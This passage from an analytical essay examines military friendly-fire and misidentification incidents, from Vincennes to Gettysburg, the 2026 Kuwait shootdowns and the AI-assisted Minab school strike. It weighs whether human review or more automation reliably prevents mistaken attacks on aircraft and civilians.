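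The operator tried to report the target to a coordination center, but his message did not get through. Procedure forbade him to fire without an order, but he fired one missile and then a second.

The Iranian operator had bad data and no approval, almost the reverse of Vincennes, where the equipment had tracked the airliner correctly and an admiral had approved the engagement. If the operator had followed the rule to hold fire when he got no reply, the airliner would have flown on. But the center might have approved the shot if it had relied on his bearing. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it strongly criticized the Iranian authorities for their failures and their incomplete explanation. Iran controlled most of the evidence, as the United States had in 1988.

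### USS Gettysburg

Gettysburg is the closest comparison because it had a later version of the same combat system and belonged to the same navy. Its crew was expecting an attack. American aircraft had bombed Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than anyone expected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers aboard thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew tagged two returning Super Hornets as "unknown" and then mistook them for missiles.

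The ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing intermittently for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the IFF was not working. They took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft, when a fault in their own ship had caused it. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the two systems worked.

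That phrase describes a different error from scenario fulfillment, though it sounds similar. The tactical information coordinator on Vincennes reported a descent that no display had shown for the airliner. The Gettysburg crew drew a wrong conclusion from displays that were missing information, and their mistaken confidence in the equipment fits automation bias better.

The ship fired at the two jets about a minute apart, at 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time on 21 December. The first crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" on a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report, too late to protect the second jet. According to The War Zone, people ignored or did not hear other calls to stop.

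U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly enough to stop a superior from making a mistake. The officer on Vincennes who suggested that the contact was a commercial aircraft had at least tried to do this. The Truman group and its cruiser also had little chance to learn each other's habits, because they had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days.

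The two inquiries judged their captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Captain Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. The Gettysburg investigators wrote that the decision to shoot was wrong given "the totality of information available" to the captain, and faulted him for not understanding the condition of his ship's equipment. By that standard, the rising altitude and civil code on Vincennes's consoles would have counted against Rogers, whether or not anyone had told him about them. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) notes that the Gettysburg inquiry also blamed people up and down the chain of command, partly for relying too much on information from the ship's technology.

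### The fighting around Iran in 2026

The F-15Es went down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, local time, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported Congressional Research Service data that also list the aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

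Little else is confirmed. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired all three missiles. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the inquiry's early findings, and Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not verify the claim. If the report is true, a lone pilot made the identification, so the case would be weak evidence about crews reviewing the output of an air-defense system. It shows that misidentification still happens, but the cause in this case is not yet known.

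The American strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February was a different kind of misidentification because planners chose a fixed target in advance, but it is relevant here because they used artificial intelligence to choose it. Two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds, and a UN-backed mission counted more than 150 people killed, most of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports.

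The available account of the planning comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. They said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir software that gathers intelligence and helps prepare targets, and expected it to detect outdated information. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and Palantir has said it is not responsible for the data.

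The pace left little time for checking. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one about every 86 seconds. Planners worked on many targets at once, so they had more than 86 seconds for each, but officials said that Maven had cut hours of work to minutes. They also said that no member of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

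If these accounts hold up, people expected the software to do the checking, but it depended on records that people had failed to update. Nobody can test the accounts against the report yet because the Pentagon has not released it. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded its release in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon would withhold it until after 3 November at the earliest.

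### The argument against relying on human review

US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". One common way to meet a requirement like this is to have a person approve each target that a computer proposes. Vincennes seems to provide a strong argument against trusting that arrangement:

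1. People were in control of the weapons.
2. They had correct data.
3. They still confirmed a false threat.
4. Human review is therefore not a dependable safeguard for automated weapons.

Premise 1 is true of Vincennes. Captain Rogers turned the firing key, and he had already decided once not to fire. The premise is less clearly true of the Patriot crews, since the Defense Science Board called their operating protocol "largely automatic".

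Premise 2 is true of the ship, but only partly true of the people aboard. The consoles held the correct altitude and the civil code, but people can review only the evidence they look at. The identification supervisor had apparently seen a genuine military code from another aircraft, and Rogers heard a false altitude from men he had reason to trust. The force air-warfare officer best supports the premise, because he could probably have discovered the mistake by checking his own readout for a few seconds.

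Premise 3 has a problem because people, not Aegis, wrongly identified the aircraft as an F-14. An operator labeled the track "assumed enemy" under a standing order, a supervisor announced the military code, and another operator typed the F-14 tag. Other people accepted the identification, but nobody on Vincennes reviewed a machine's recommendation the way the approver of an automated weapon would.

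P. W. Singer, a writer on military technology, gave a different account in *Wired for War* (2009), writing that the crew trusted the computer even though the hard data contradicted it, and that nobody was willing to challenge it. The investigators' record does not support this, because the hard data came from the computer. Singer has a small point about the F-14 tag, which probably looked more authoritative on a large screen than it would have sounded coming from a colleague. But if the crew had trusted Aegis about the altitude, they would have told the captain that the aircraft was climbing.

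This limits how far the case applies to automated weapons, but it is still relevant because a reviewer can fail to catch a false claim whether it comes from a computer or a petty officer. On Vincennes, several people with authority were busy and short of time, and they accepted a claim without checking evidence that was within reach. Someone approving a computer's targets could do the same. A computer could, however, show the approver an altitude directly, without anybody having to read it aloud.

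The conclusion also depends on what "dependable" means. Any single failure, including Vincennes, disproves the claim that a human check never fails, but it can't show whether such failures are rare. The case supports the narrower claim that a check can fail even when the right answer is on the reviewer's own console. A government that offers human approval as its main protection against mistaken attacks therefore has to explain what the approver will look at, how long he will have and what else he will be doing.

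### Would more automation have saved the airliner?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that because the recorded track was correct, a system that acted on it and ignored the crew's shouted reports would not have fired on the airliner.

Whether a computer would have spared the airliner depends on its rule for firing. When Vincennes launched its missiles, the airliner was 10 miles away and flying toward the ship's vicinity at 385 knots. It had not answered any warning and was still classed as an assumed enemy. A computer with a rule to fire at any assumed enemy that came within 10 miles and ignored warnings would have killed all 290 people aboard, even with perfect data. A rule that also required a military code or a descent would have spared them, but it would also have spared an attacker who climbed and sent a civil code, the possibility that worried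 Admiral Crowe. Someone has to decide how much of that risk to accept before a computer can apply any rule.

The Patriot, Flight 752 and Gettysburg cases make the proposal look worse. Vincennes had good data on the decisive points, but the next ship may not, because in each of these cases the equipment was wrong or incomplete. An automatic launcher connected to the misaligned radar near Tehran would have had the same false bearing as the operator. The Patriot computers classified aircraft as missiles. Aegis had developed faults by 2024. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem found on Gettysburg existed "across the board", and another put the cost of correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident at more than $55 million.

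Computers could have the more modest job of looking for contradictions. On Vincennes, a program could have compared the typed F-14 tag with the civil code in the same track's file and prompted an operator to resolve the conflict. After Minab, Palantir added similar tools to Maven. According to a person familiar with them, they recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and they have already found some. No published test measures how many errors they find or how many false warnings they give. Such a tool would have been little help at Minab unless it could read the separate system where the analyst had recorded the changes.

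The Patriot cases are often the main argument against more automation. SpaceNews read the Defense Science Board's summary as finding that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy. The board did recommend "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. On this reading, Patriot crews deferred to a machine that was wrong, so people should have more control over the machine and more practice in questioning it.

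That reading is sensible, but the published evidence that operators deferred to the system is indirect. It consists of how the Army trained them and the information the system gave them. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It also wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone" on the battlefield, with weak connections to other radars and sometimes even to its own headquarters. An operator with no other source of information may follow the computer without being biased. A veto would help him only if he also had other information on which to base it.

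In another 2003 incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board wrote that the battery was believed to be an enemy missile system. This time the person controlling the fighter's weapon, rather than a Patriot crew, seems to have deferred to a false warning, with little time to look for a second source.

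Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared Patriot with the Navy's Aegis in their 2024 study of automation bias and argued that an organization's doctrine and training help determine how far its people defer to a machine. Their argument is more useful than a general preference for people or computers, because an air-defense crew can run the same equipment with an operator who approves every shot or one who only watches for mistakes, and these jobs require different skills.

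A human check also has a cost that is easy to leave out when every example is a mistaken shot. Suppose a computer wrongly calls 1 percent of harmless aircraft attackers and misses 1 percent of real attackers. Add a person who independently stops 90 percent of the mistaken shots but also blocks 5 percent of the justified ones. The share of harmless aircraft that come under fire falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, while the share of attackers that get through rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent:

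1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.06

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a navy facing missiles and an airline whose planes fly past its ships may reasonably want different systems. If the person just accepts the computer's judgment, neither number changes much.

### How often human checks work

An argument based on shootdowns will make human judgment look worse than it is, because shootdowns get long reports and nobody investigates the cases in which a sailor looks again at an aircraft and decides not to shoot.

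Human review has some recorded successes. The naval officer in Cohen and colleagues' interviews held his fire against a silent aircraft flying low toward his cruiser because its speed and course did not fit an attack, and the aircraft turned out to be friendly. The best-known case is from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system for nuclear warning reported several missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so he kept a false warning from going further but did not cancel a strike.

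Human review partly worked aboard Vincennes before it failed that same morning. Captain Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft had not used a fighter's radar. If the altitude reports had stayed correct, people might now cite Vincennes as a case where a human check worked, though the incident might also have gone unnoticed.

Another example might be a third Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg targeted on the night of the shootdown but did not fire on. Air Force Times gives no reason, so a person may have stopped the engagement, or the crew may have run out of time.

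These examples prove that human checks can work, but neither they nor the disasters show how often. To calculate a rate, an investigator would have to know how often crews faced a false threat and how often somebody stopped the engagement. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft among some 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,000, but that figure doesn't measure how well review worked, because most of those flights probably never caused an alarm for anyone to check. Two shootdowns could mean that the system misclassified four friendly aircraft and crews stopped two engagements, so review worked half the time, or that it misclassified 200 and crews stopped 198, so review worked 99 percent of the time.

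Militaries could collect the missing numbers by recording every time someone rejected an engagement that a system or an operator had proposed, and later establishing what the target was. Exercises with airliner-like targets, of the kind Fogarty recommended, would provide a more reliable count because the organizers know what each target represents. Without such data, claims that people are the weak link or the last line of defense are generalizations from memorable incidents.

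### Deliberate deception

Vincennes picked up the stray Mode II code by accident, probably from a military aircraft parked behind the airliner. But an enemy trying to make the ship fire at Flight 655 could hardly have chosen a better signal. It was brief and weak, and it appeared to identify the airliner as the aircraft the crew was already worried about.

The general idea predates military AI. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, argued in a 1981 article on strategic deception that reinforcing a target's existing beliefs works better than trying to change them. A false cue that fits a reviewer's beliefs should therefore get past the reviewer more easily than an equally well-made one that does not.

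This would be true even of a reviewer with no bias. Suppose he will approve an attack once he is 90 percent sure that the target is hostile, and a forged signal seems nine times as likely to come from an enemy as from a harmless aircraft. If he starts at even odds that the target is hostile, one forgery takes him to 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and he approves. If he starts at odds of 1 to 9, the same forgery takes him only to even odds. The deceiver would then need a second forgery of the same quality that seemed independent of the first, so the reviewer's higher initial expectation of an enemy halves the number of forgeries needed.

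A biased reviewer would be even easier to fool, because he might also discount evidence against what he expects. Events aboard Vincennes are consistent with this, since the F-14 report spread to other ships while the suggestion of a commercial aircraft had no effect. But the crew had reasons other than expectation to take the F-14 report more seriously. It arrived earlier and included a specific code, and ignoring a real fighter could have gotten them killed.

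Expectation also influenced Petrov, but in his case it helped prevent an error. The warning of a handful of missiles did not match his idea of an American attack, and he doubted it. A false warning of hundreds might have been more convincing because it would have fit that idea. This makes it hard to treat his decision as proof that human judgment is a reliable defense.

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that artificial intelligence could make deception more effective, contrary to the common assumption that better sensors and computers will make the battlefield transparent. An enemy who can forge inputs to an automated weapon may also fool its human approver if both rely on the same sensors.

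The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg, the Patriot batteries and the Iranian unit all erred without an enemy's help. These cases show that false or missing information can lead crews to shoot at harmless aircraft, but they do not show that an adversary could cause such an error deliberately. The adversary would have to know what the crew expected, deliver the false cue at the right moment and keep better evidence from reaching anyone who might act on it. A crew that suspected forgery might also demand more proof. An exercise could test this by giving the same false transponder code to crews who had been warned of an air attack and crews who had not, then counting how many in each group checked it against a second source.

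But suspicion can also get civilians killed. The task force's 1988 guidance about attackers who seem normal was a precaution against deception. A crew that takes such a warning seriously will be harder to fool with a disguised attacker, but it will also give less weight to a civil transponder code, a steady climb and a published route. The pilot of a real airliner has little else to show that the plane is civilian.
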